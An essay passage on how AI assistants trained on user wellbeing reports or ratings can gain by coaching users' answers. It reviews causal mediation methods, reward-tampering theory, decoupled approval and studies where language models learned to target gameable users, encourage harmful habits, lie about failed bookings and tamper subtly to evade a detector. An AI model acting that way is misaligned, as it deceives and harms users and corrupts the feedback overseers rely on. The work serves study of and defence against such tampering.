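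Andrews and Didelez describe how the assumption could fail unnoticed. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by helping people walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, so it slows only people who don't have surgery. It also causes bad surgical scars, so it directly lowers quality of life only for people who do. The gene doesn't affect both walking speed and quality of life at a given speed in either group, so the usual checks find nothing wrong. The assumption still fails because the gene links the speed people would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it.

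Reticence could play the same role for an assistant. Reticent people might understate their wellbeing unless someone has coached them, and might gain less from the assistant because they confide less in it. In the worked example, the formula would still give the right average, because reticence would lower a person's answer by the same amount whatever their wellbeing. If it lowered answers by a percentage instead, the average would be wrong.

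Some researchers avoid the assumption by estimating interventional effects, which *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) describes as substitutes for natural effects. To define them, researchers imagine giving each person a level of the mediator drawn at random from a group, instead of the level that person would have had. They still have to measure the mediator to estimate these effects.

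### Wellbeing is missing from the data

Researchers can measure blood pressure and walking speed, but they never observe wellbeing (W). Because they don't know any user's level of wellbeing, they don't know what control users report at each level or how many treated users are at each level. They therefore can't calculate either term of the mediation formula, even if all its assumptions are true.

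Suppose a randomized trial finds that an assistant raises the average report by 1.0. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Change in W | Change in Z | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives improved | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| The assistant mostly coached | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Lives got worse | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

If each change is the same for everyone, the explanations all predict the same answers for each user, not just the same average. A trial with a million participants would estimate the 1.0 very precisely but still give no evidence for one row over another. Using the questionnaire score as the mediator wouldn't help either, because the researcher would be assuming that the whole effect on the score was an effect on wellbeing.

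### When the split depends on the order

In the worked example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because Y = W + Z. Pearl shows that this always holds in linear models but can fail in others. Suppose instead that Y = W × Z, where Z is how generously people use the scale. If an assistant raises W from 6 to 7 and Z from 1.0 to 1.1, the report rises from 6.0 to 7.7, a gain of 1.7.

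| Which change comes first | Gain from wellbeing | Gain from the reporting process |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 7 × 1.0 − 6 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 7 × 1.1 − 7 × 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Reporting process | 7 × 1.1 − 6 × 1.1 = 1.1 | 6 × 1.1 − 6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |

The disputed 0.1 exists only because both things changed. Robins and colleagues call the 1.0 a pure indirect effect and the 1.1 a total indirect effect. Either is a legitimate way to divide the gain, so even someone who knew W and Z exactly would have to choose between them.

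1.0 is the better choice for giving credit. If the assistant had raised Z to 1.5, the second method would have credited wellbeing with 7 × 1.5 − 6 × 1.5 = 1.5, although the user's life would have improved by the same amount. A system rewarded by the second method could still gain by influencing how people report. Holding Z at its baseline keeps the credit at 1.0 however much the system inflates the answers.

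### A second measure

Researchers can sometimes work around an unmeasured mediator if they have other measurements that depend on it. *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with two imperfect measurements, or proxies. For a wellbeing assistant, the proxies might be a relative's rating of the user's life from 0 to 100 and a record of how often the user goes out with friends.

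The assistant must affect the relative's rating only through the user's wellbeing. It may affect the outings directly, for instance by reminding people to call their friends, but whatever makes the outings an inaccurate guide to wellbeing must be unrelated to the errors in the relative's rating and in the user's own report. The proxies must also vary enough with wellbeing to provide the missing information, and the usual mediation assumptions, including cross-world independence, still apply.

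Researchers then use the control group to estimate how users' reports change with relatives' ratings. Relatives make mistakes, so a simple comparison would make the relationship look too weak. The record of outings lets researchers correct for this. Suppose a ten-point difference in relatives' ratings corresponds to a one-point difference in users' reports. If relatives rate coached users one point higher than control users on average, coaching has raised reports by 0.1 points through wellbeing. The other 0.9 points of the rise came through the reporting process.

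The method fails if the assistant can influence the relative's rating other than through the user's wellbeing. A coached user may tell their sister that their life is an 8, and she may believe it. If her rating then rises by ten points, the calculation will attribute the full 1.0 to wellbeing, and the data may not reveal the mistake.

The proxies also have to track wellbeing in the intended sense. A sister may notice that her brother seems happier without knowing that his happiness depends on a false belief about his marriage. The false belief doesn't matter under hedonism, but under the Success Theory her judgment and the wellbeing report could agree and both be wrong.

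Survey researchers have better second measures for some other questions than for wellbeing, for which there is no public record. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to frequently asked questions about survey methods, gives the examples of comparing people's reports of voting with public records and their health ratings with medical tests.

### Vignettes and calibration questions

Another approach is to measure the reporting process itself. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from Amartya Sen of why this matters. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical and educational facilities, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Taken at face value, these reports would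 wrongly rank Kerala as less healthy than Bihar.

King and colleagues use anchoring vignettes, in which people rate fictional characters on the same scale they use to rate themselves. In one example about political influence, Moses lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence, while Alison's neighbours are about to vote out the politician who ignored the problem. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings should reflect differences in how people use the scale.

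Researchers could ask users to rate the life of Maria, who likes her job but sleeps badly and rarely sees her friends. If control users rate her life 5.0 on average and coached users rate it 5.9, coaching seems to have made people rate lives 0.9 points more generously. Subtracting this from the 1.0-point rise in users' reports about their own lives leaves a 0.1-point rise in wellbeing, which is correct.

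The correction relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described life the same way, apart from random errors. Coaching may easily violate response consistency. A user who has learned how contented people answer might apply the lesson only to their own life and still rate Maria's at 5.0, and the correction would then remove nothing. Fondness for the assistant causes the same problem, since a user who overstates their own wellbeing to please it has no reason to overstate Maria's.

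Real improvements can violate the second assumption. The economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that people may fill in missing details from their own lives. Someone who now sleeps well and sees more of their friends might imagine a happier Maria and rate her higher. The correction would remove part of a genuine gain.

Vignettes also give the assistant a new way to cheat if the developer rewards the corrected score. The assistant can widen the gap between the user's rating of their own life and their rating of Maria's by making them judge Maria's life more harshly. If Maria's rating falls from 5.0 to 4.0, the corrected score rises by one point even though the user's life hasn't improved. Keeping the vignettes secret would make it harder to target particular stories, but the assistant could still encourage a low opinion of other people's lives in general.

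Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, extend the idea beyond fictional lives. Their calibration questions can be any questions that should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle looks on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked 3,358 online workers 18 of these questions, some visual and some vignettes. They found that two numbers describe a person's scale use well: a shifter for how high the person's answers tend to be, and a stretcher for how spread out the answers are.

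Their correction works well on questions where researchers know the true answer. People also rated their height on a scale from 0 to 100. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the raw ratings, and 0.85 after correction. For weight, the correction raised the figure from 0.40 to 0.91.

The method can separate a real improvement from its side effects on scale use. If a good mood raises someone's wellbeing and also makes them give higher numbers to everything, the correction based on calibration questions will remove the general inflation and leave the real improvement. But this works only for habits that affect all kinds of question. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these habits explain about three-fifths of the variation in scale use. A lesson about life satisfaction would probably not change how dark a circle looks,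 so questions about circles would fail to detect most or all of the 0.9. Answers about circles are harder for an assistant to influence, but for the same reason they are less useful for detecting its effect on ratings of life.

Comparing people with their own earlier answers doesn't solve the problem either, because scale use changes over time. When some participants answered again, typically seven weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in the shifter persisted. Benjamin and colleagues share Goff's concern that a treatment may change scale use. Kaiser (2026), commenting on their paper, lists how scale use responds to interventions as one of the questions still to investigate.

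Researchers can also ask people to rate their earlier life again by today's standards. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which people's answers rose from 5 to 5.5 after therapy or a cash transfer, but they now say that the old 5 was really a 3. By that measure, they gained 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Changing standards can therefore hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one. But the calculation depends on people's memories, and an assistant could persuade a user that they used to be miserable.

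### Comparing the questions with each other

If a questionnaire has several items, researchers can also test for measurement invariance. They check whether people with the same overall level of wellbeing answer particular items differently depending on their group. Suppose coaching makes users agree more strongly that their life is close to their ideal but doesn't change their answers to the other four statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The statement about the ideal would stand out, and researchers could drop it.

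The test needs something reliable to compare each item with. King and colleagues point out that researchers often choose items that experts consider unbiased, without explaining how the experts know. Other researchers compare each item with the average of the rest. This assumes that the rest are unbiased on average, and the assumption becomes inconsistent when each item is tested in turn.

If coaching raises a user's agreement with all five statements by one point, their total might go from 20 to 25 without any item standing out. A system rewarded for the total has a strong incentive to raise every answer this way, and a real improvement could produce the same pattern. Passing the test therefore shows that the items moved together, but not whether the assistant influenced the answers.

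### Taking the assistant apart

In 2010, Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed dividing the treatment instead of manipulating the mediator. In their example, they assumed that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes cause them without affecting blood pressure. The effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking. Researchers can estimate this effect from existing data under further assumptions, and can check the estimate in a trial once such cigarettes exist. Effects defined this way are called separable effects.

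Coaching in the worked example might combine useful advice with the lesson that contented people answer 8. If the advice accounts for the 0.1 improvement in wellbeing and the lesson for the other 0.9 of the rise in reports, an assistant that gives only the advice will produce an average report of 6.1. A trial comparing it with no assistant would find the correct effect on wellbeing, 0.1, without measuring wellbeing. This is a more precise version of testing an assistant that never discusses how people rate their lives.

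Testing an advice-only version of the assistant is attractive because it relies on a real experiment, but the developer has to assume that the advice changes reports only through wellbeing. Researchers in the cigarette trial could check whether nicotine-free cigarettes left blood pressure unchanged, but the developer has no such check. Some parts of a conversation probably can't be divided, because one kind remark can both comfort a user and make them want to please the assistant. And if the developer keeps training the advice-only version on users' reports, that version may learn to use its advice to coach users on what to report.

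### Bounds and allowances

Researchers can avoid relying on an untestable assumption by calculating the range of answers that remain possible without it. In the example with good and poor lives, the mediation formula put the effect through wellbeing at 5 percentage points. Without the assumption about different worlds, the bounds from Robins and colleagues range from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 35. More participants wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the percentages as exact. The calculation also requires researchers to observe whose life is good. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) derives bounds for hidden mediators, but these still require suitable proxies.

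Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds where possible, and note that some researchers find it more useful to ask how far an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. If an assistant raises reports by 1.0, wellbeing has improved as long as the reporting process added less than 1.0. Bounds based on ordinary surveys may be too narrow for a system that learns to raise answers. Gallup's political questions moved answers by 0.6, so a developer might allow for a shift of up to 0.6 in either direction and put the gain in wellbeing between 0.4 and 1.6. But coaching shifts the reporting process by 0.9, so the true gain is 0.1, which is below that range.

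A larger allowance would make the range correct but wouldn't give the system a better reward. With an allowance of 0.9, the gain from coaching is at least 0.1, and the gain from help is between −0.4 and 1.4. If the developer rewards the lowest possible gain, coaching earns 0.1 and help earns −0.4, so the system will still coach. Subtracting the same allowance for every action never changes their ranking. To change it, the developer would have to subtract more for coaching than for help, which requires knowing how much each one changes the way people report.

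## When does a system rewarded for reports gain by changing how people report?

If developers can't reliably subtract the effect of coaching from users' answers, they could instead look for a design in which coaching doesn't increase the system's reward. This requires knowing which parts of the world a given reward encourages a system to influence. A causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also includes the system's decisions and its reward, can help them find out.

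### Decisions and rewards in the graph

In a causal influence diagram, squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities that training maximises), and circles, called chance nodes, are all other variables. Arrows into circles and diamonds show causal influence, as in any causal graph, while arrows into squares show what the system can observe before it decides.

In the diagram for a wellbeing assistant, the action (A) is a square, and wellbeing (W), the reporting process (Z) and the report (Y) are circles. The reward is a diamond with an arrow from Y, because the developer rewards the assistant according to the report. If the assistant can see the user's earlier reports, arrows run from those reports to A. Two paths lead from the action to the reward: A→W→Y→reward and A→Z→Y→reward.

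Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. They imagine that the system could choose its influence on one variable separately from its influence on everything else. If that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the variable. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more on average.)

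In the worked example, the system's best action is to coach, which leads to a report of 7.0. If W stayed at its coaching value of 6.1 but Z took its value under help, 0, the report would fall to 6.1, so the system has an incentive to influence Z. It also has an incentive to influence W, because combining coaching's effect on Z with help's effect on W would raise the report to 7.4. These differences are natural indirect effects, as in mediation analysis, but with the system's best action as the baseline.

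A developer doesn't need to know these numbers to see where such an incentive might arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the reward, so the system can't gain by controlling it. If there is a path, some choice of numbers makes the reward depend on that path. The proof covers a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one.

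The paper's example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the recommender can gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. The path from posts through opinions to clicks has the same form as A→Z→Y, so the diagram for the wellbeing assistant also allows an incentive to influence the reporting process.

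### What a path doesn't prove

Everitt and colleagues warn in their work on reward tampering that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. If nothing the assistant says could change how a particular user answers, the system has nothing to gain from the arrow from A to Z in that user's case.

The criterion also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose coaching added only 0.3 through Z. Coaching would then lead to a report of 6.4, so the system would help instead, which leads to 6.5. The system would still have an instrumental control incentive over Z, because combining help's effect on W with coaching's effect on Z would raise the report to 6.8. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from an intention, which depends on why the agent chose its policy. A system that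 helps the user hasn't chosen its action for the sake of Z, even if it would benefit from controlling Z.

The criterion is therefore more useful for identifying safe designs than unsafe ones. If a developer removes every path through Z, for example by rating actions separately from carrying them out or by preventing the system from influencing the standard of judgement, the incentive disappears whatever the numbers are.

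### Changing the reward function or its input

A system can tamper with its reward function, which is usually a computer program, or with the information that program receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. The program still rewards arriving, but it receives a false location.

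How a wellbeing report is classified depends on how the developer uses it. If the program uses the number on the survey form directly as the reward, the report is an input. Coaching is then input tampering, because it changes the relationship between how someone's life is going and that number. Everitt and colleagues represent this relationship with a separate variable, which plays the same role as Z. They count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond an intended range, so a user who reads the scale slightly differently after a good night's sleep needn't be a problem. But the developer has to set that range, and theories of wellbeing differ on which changes in a person's standards are acceptable.

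The developer may instead use the answers to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how good a conversation was. Coached answers then change the reward function itself, which is feedback tampering. If coached users give high answers, the reward model may learn to score coaching highly, and the assistant would then be rewarded for coaching even people who never filled in a survey.

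### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both problems with a simple grid, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. The reward at each step is

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are d = 1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with the opposite values, so its reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent visits a tile representing the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also change the values itself. Each time it steps on one of two other tiles, d or r switches between −1 and 1.

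If one diamond and one rock are in the goal area, the intended and faulty reward functions both give a reward of 0. If the agent sets both d and r to 1, the same arrangement gives 2. An optimal standard agent, which maximises the reward it observes, therefore sets both to 1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. It can do this by stepping once on the tile that controls d and then avoiding the user, whose correction would change r back to −1.

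In another version, the reward function stays fixed but depends on the agent's view, which covers only four nearby squares. Visiting a special tile places a fake diamond over part of that view. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. This is closer to coaching, since the reward function works as designed but receives misleading observations.

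The fake diamonds have a drawback for the agent, because they hide things it may need to see. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears if the agent and the reward function use different observations. This is the case for a wellbeing assistant, which learns about the user's life from their conversations, while the reward function receives only the survey answer. The assistant can therefore distort the answer and still know how the user is doing.

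### Why capability matters

A stronger system can gain more from the same path in the diagram because it can find more effective ways to use it. A weak assistant might only discover a clumsy form of coaching that adds 0.2 through Z, which is too little for training to favour it over helping. If a better assistant finds the version that adds 0.9, training will favour coaching even though the reward is unchanged. An assistant that behaved well in early tests could therefore start coaching after an upgrade.

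A more capable assistant should be better at both helping users and coaching their answers. Coaching will probably often become easier faster than helping, because improving someone's life often depends on money, health and other people, most of which an assistant can't change, while it can influence a user's answers in an ordinary conversation. This will vary between users.

### Language models and simulated users

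*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings leads language models to manipulate people. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

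The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
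| Politics | An opinion on a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had given mostly harmless replies. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times the size of the original.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers added users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and treated the others appropriately.

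The model could recognise gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it didn't need such an obvious clue. In one follow-up test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, the opening information was identical, so the model had to tell users apart during the conversation. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. These follow-up tests used equal numbers of both groups, so the percentages might be different if gameable users were rare.

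A developer who checked only the average answer in a wellbeing survey would probably miss such targeting. If an assistant coached only 2% of its users and raised their answers by 0.9 through Z, the average would rise by 0.018.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

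The researchers also had one model write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but this result suggests that developers shouldn't treat an assistant's stated concern for wellbeing as evidence that it is improving users' lives.

The main weakness of these experiments is that language models played the users. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting harmful choices led to good experiences, which raised users' later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. That seems reasonable, although real feedback is also sparser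 and noisier than the ratings in the experiments, which could make a small minority harder to learn about.

The experiments also differ from coaching because conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model couldn't gradually change anyone's standards. In the therapy setting it didn't need to, because gameable users already approved of harmful encouragement. The booking lies are closer to coaching because they raise the user's rating by creating a false belief, without getting the user a ticket.

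### Feedback from real users

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. There is also evidence from commercial chatbots.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a reply. Users add one to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted hearts no weight in one version, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

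| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user hadn't asked to stop. It had learned to imitate the end of a conversation, when people tend to give hearts. This influences Z by changing the setting in which people give feedback.

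But the goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the increase. If each additional goodbye doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, the additional goodbyes would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users may have enjoyed these conversations more, or they may simply give more hearts to a cheerful chatbot. Han and colleagues measured reactions, not how users' lives were going, so their results fit both explanations.

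A more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because most of its evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

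This doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that users later regret, but, like a delayed survey, it would leave the path through Z open.

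*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions to it. Each type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, and people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users. But the pattern suggests a system trained to collect thumbs-up ratings could gain from such conversations.

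Asking users later would probably catch only some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or helped to write, and these users often said soon afterwards that they regretted it. In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, and often acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended and expressed no regret, so they might well have rated the assistant well in a later survey too.

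## Does rating an action apart from carrying it out remove that gain?

A thumbs-up rates something the chatbot has just done, so the chatbot's action can influence its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes breaking this link by having people rate an action chosen separately from the one the system carried out. If coaching makes a user more generous, the higher rating goes to whichever action the user was asked about, which may not be coaching.

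### Two choices at each step

A policy gives each possible action a probability. In decoupled approval, the system uses its policy twice at every step:

1. It picks an action and carries it out.
2. It picks a second action from the same probabilities, independently of the first.
3. The user rates the second action.
4. Training adjusts the policy using that rating only.

The two actions may be the same, but only by chance. The user should judge the second action by all its consequences, including distant ones, so training can ignore later ratings. Researchers call such training myopic.

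Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a simpler method, in which the system describes an action and waits for a rating before taking it. Coaching couldn't then affect its own rating, because it wouldn't have happened yet. But the system would have to wait for a person before every action, whereas decoupled approval lets people give their ratings afterwards.

### Why an equal increase cancels

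A common way to train a policy is to store it as a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and change them a little after each rating. If π(k) is the probability of the second action, k, the update is

θ ← θ + α × rating × ∇ log π(k)

Here α scales the update, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The higher the rating, the further the update goes in that direction.

Now let the action carried out add an amount c to whatever rating the user gives next. The rating becomes δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the rating the user would otherwise have given. Leaving out α, the average update is

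E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The second term is a product of two averages because c depends on the first action and the system chose k independently. The last average is always zero:

E[∇ log π(k)] = Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing every action up by the same amount changes nothing. So on average, the policy moves exactly as it would have without the distortion. But in ordinary training, the rating is about the action carried out, so c is linked to the direction of the update, and training favours actions with a large c.

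### Help and coach, rated apart

Suppose the developer asks the user how much each action would improve their life. The user would normally answer correctly, rating help 0.5 and coaching 0.1, but coaching adds 0.9 to any rating the user gives afterwards.

| Action carried out | Rating of help | Rating of coach |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Coach | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training compares 0.5 for help with 1.0 for coaching, because it rates each action only after the system has taken it. Decoupled approval uses all four ratings. Help scores 0.4 higher than coaching in both rows, so training moves the policy towards helping, however often the system coaches.

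The increase doesn't have to be exactly equal. If coached users doubled every rating instead, help would still lead by 1.0 to 0.2. But if they gave everything the top rating, the second row would contain no information, and a system that coached everyone would have nothing to learn from.

A developer can also reintroduce the problem by pooling ratings from different stages of training. For example, an early version of the assistant might coach 10% of the time and a later one 90% of the time, with equal numbers of conversations. Each version also asks about coaching as often as it coaches. Most ratings of coaching then come from the later version, whose users have mostly been coached and rate generously, and most ratings of help come from the earlier one. The pooled averages are 0.84 for coaching and 0.66 for help, although help averages 0.4 higher than coaching within each version.

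Uesato and colleagues found this effect in a variant of their method that keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. They corrected it by giving more weight to ratings of actions that the system rarely asks about. In a test with two actions, the worse one added 10 to every rating. The system preferred the better action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, and in 15 without it. A system that asked only about the action it had just taken never passed 80%.

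### Actions that raise their own ratings

Uesato and colleagues assume that an action raises all ratings equally, but they think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular. For example, an assistant might coach users to believe that learning to see life positively matters more than anything else. Those users might then rate coaching at 1.0 but still rate help at 0.5.

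If the system coaches in a share q of cases, the average rating of coaching is 0.1 + 0.9q. This is higher than the 0.5 rating for help when q is above 4/9, or about 44%. Below that share, training makes coaching rarer, which lowers its average rating further. Above it, coaching becomes more common and its rating rises, until the system coaches everyone. A system that starts by choosing between the two at random coaches half the time, so it is already above the threshold.

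Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they haven't proved it. The worked example supports them, since a system that starts out coaching 10% of users will tend to learn to help. But the threshold is lower for a more persuasive assistant. If coaching raised its own rating by 1.8 instead of 0.9, a system that started out coaching more than 22% of users would tend to learn to coach.

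Real coaching would probably fall between the two cases. Teaching people how contented people answer may well raise most ratings, and so may fondness for the assistant. If coaching raises its own rating by 0.9 and the rating of help by more than 0.5, help still rates higher whatever the share. But an assistant that explains why its methods work, as a good one often should, will tend to raise the ratings of those methods most.

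### Apples behind a door

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulated world where a pair of movable blocks stores the agent's feedback. In their Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored number ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

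| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval (rates the action just taken) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with untouchable rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The agent with decoupled approval tampered no more often. The two approval agents differ only in which action the rating is about, so decoupling explains the fall from 18% to 6%. The larger fall, from 78% to 18%, came with several changes, including myopic training and much more informative feedback. Approval agents that used a different learning algorithm tampered more, in 26% of episodes when coupled and 12% when decoupled.

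The coupled agent collected apples as intended until it came near a block. It then threw the block to raise its feedback and went back to collecting apples, but it didn't seek out blocks. Myopic training might therefore be enough where chances to tamper are rare, but a wellbeing assistant has a chance to tamper in every conversation.

The researchers also tried using a trained detector to penalise tampering. The detector caught all of the tampering by a standard agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A developer who penalised an assistant whenever a detector flagged coaching could likewise teach it to coach more subtly, whereas decoupled approval doesn't require anyone to recognise coaching.

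If the rater does recognise tampering, decoupling may add little. In a second task, the rater had learned to disapprove of tampering, and the coupled and decoupled agents in the table's format each tampered in only 1% of episodes.

All these ratings came from a program. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent on rewards it couldn't tamper with, then used its estimates of how good each action was as the approval. The ratings were therefore well informed even for actions nobody had carried out, and fatigue didn't limit them over about 100 million training steps. Far fewer ratings might be enough, since the researchers point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. For wellbeing, making the ratings accurate is a harder problem than reducing their number.

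### From a report to a forecast

Users answering a wellbeing survey describe their current lives, but to rate a proposed action they have to predict its effects. Better sleep may take months to change someone's life, so a rating of 0.5 for help is a forecast. The user may never learn whether it was right, because the system may have done something else.

Replacing the report with a forecast gives up evidence, because even a distorted report depends partly on what has happened to the user, while a forecast depends on what they believe about sleep or positive thinking. In the worked example, help still scores higher than coaching unless users overrate coaching, relative to help, by more than 0.4. If they expect 0.3 from help and 0.6 from coaching, the system will learn to coach, even though nobody has influenced their answers. Decoupled approval prevents the action carried out from influencing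 the forecasts, but it can't correct users' own mistakes.

Conversations are also hard to rate without carrying them out, because a user who reads a whole coaching conversation to rate it has received the coaching. The developer could show a one-line summary instead, and many users would probably give a low rating to "teach you that contented people answer 8". But a summary of the sleep advice wouldn't show whether the advice was good, and if the assistant wrote the summaries, training might favour ones that oversold its plans. Other people could read and rate the full conversation without affecting the user, though they would know less about the user's life.

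Uesato and colleagues expect people to find large actions easier to rate than small ones, such as a robot's proposed destination rather than a series of motor commands. Similarly, a user could judge a month of help with sleep more easily than a single sentence of advice. But a month-long plan leaves plenty of room for coaching that the user didn't foresee when rating it.

### Forecasts without outcomes

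In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study what happens when forecasts guide the training of language models. At each step, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains the model to maximise the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think for as long as necessary or commission research, but must not use what happened after the action.

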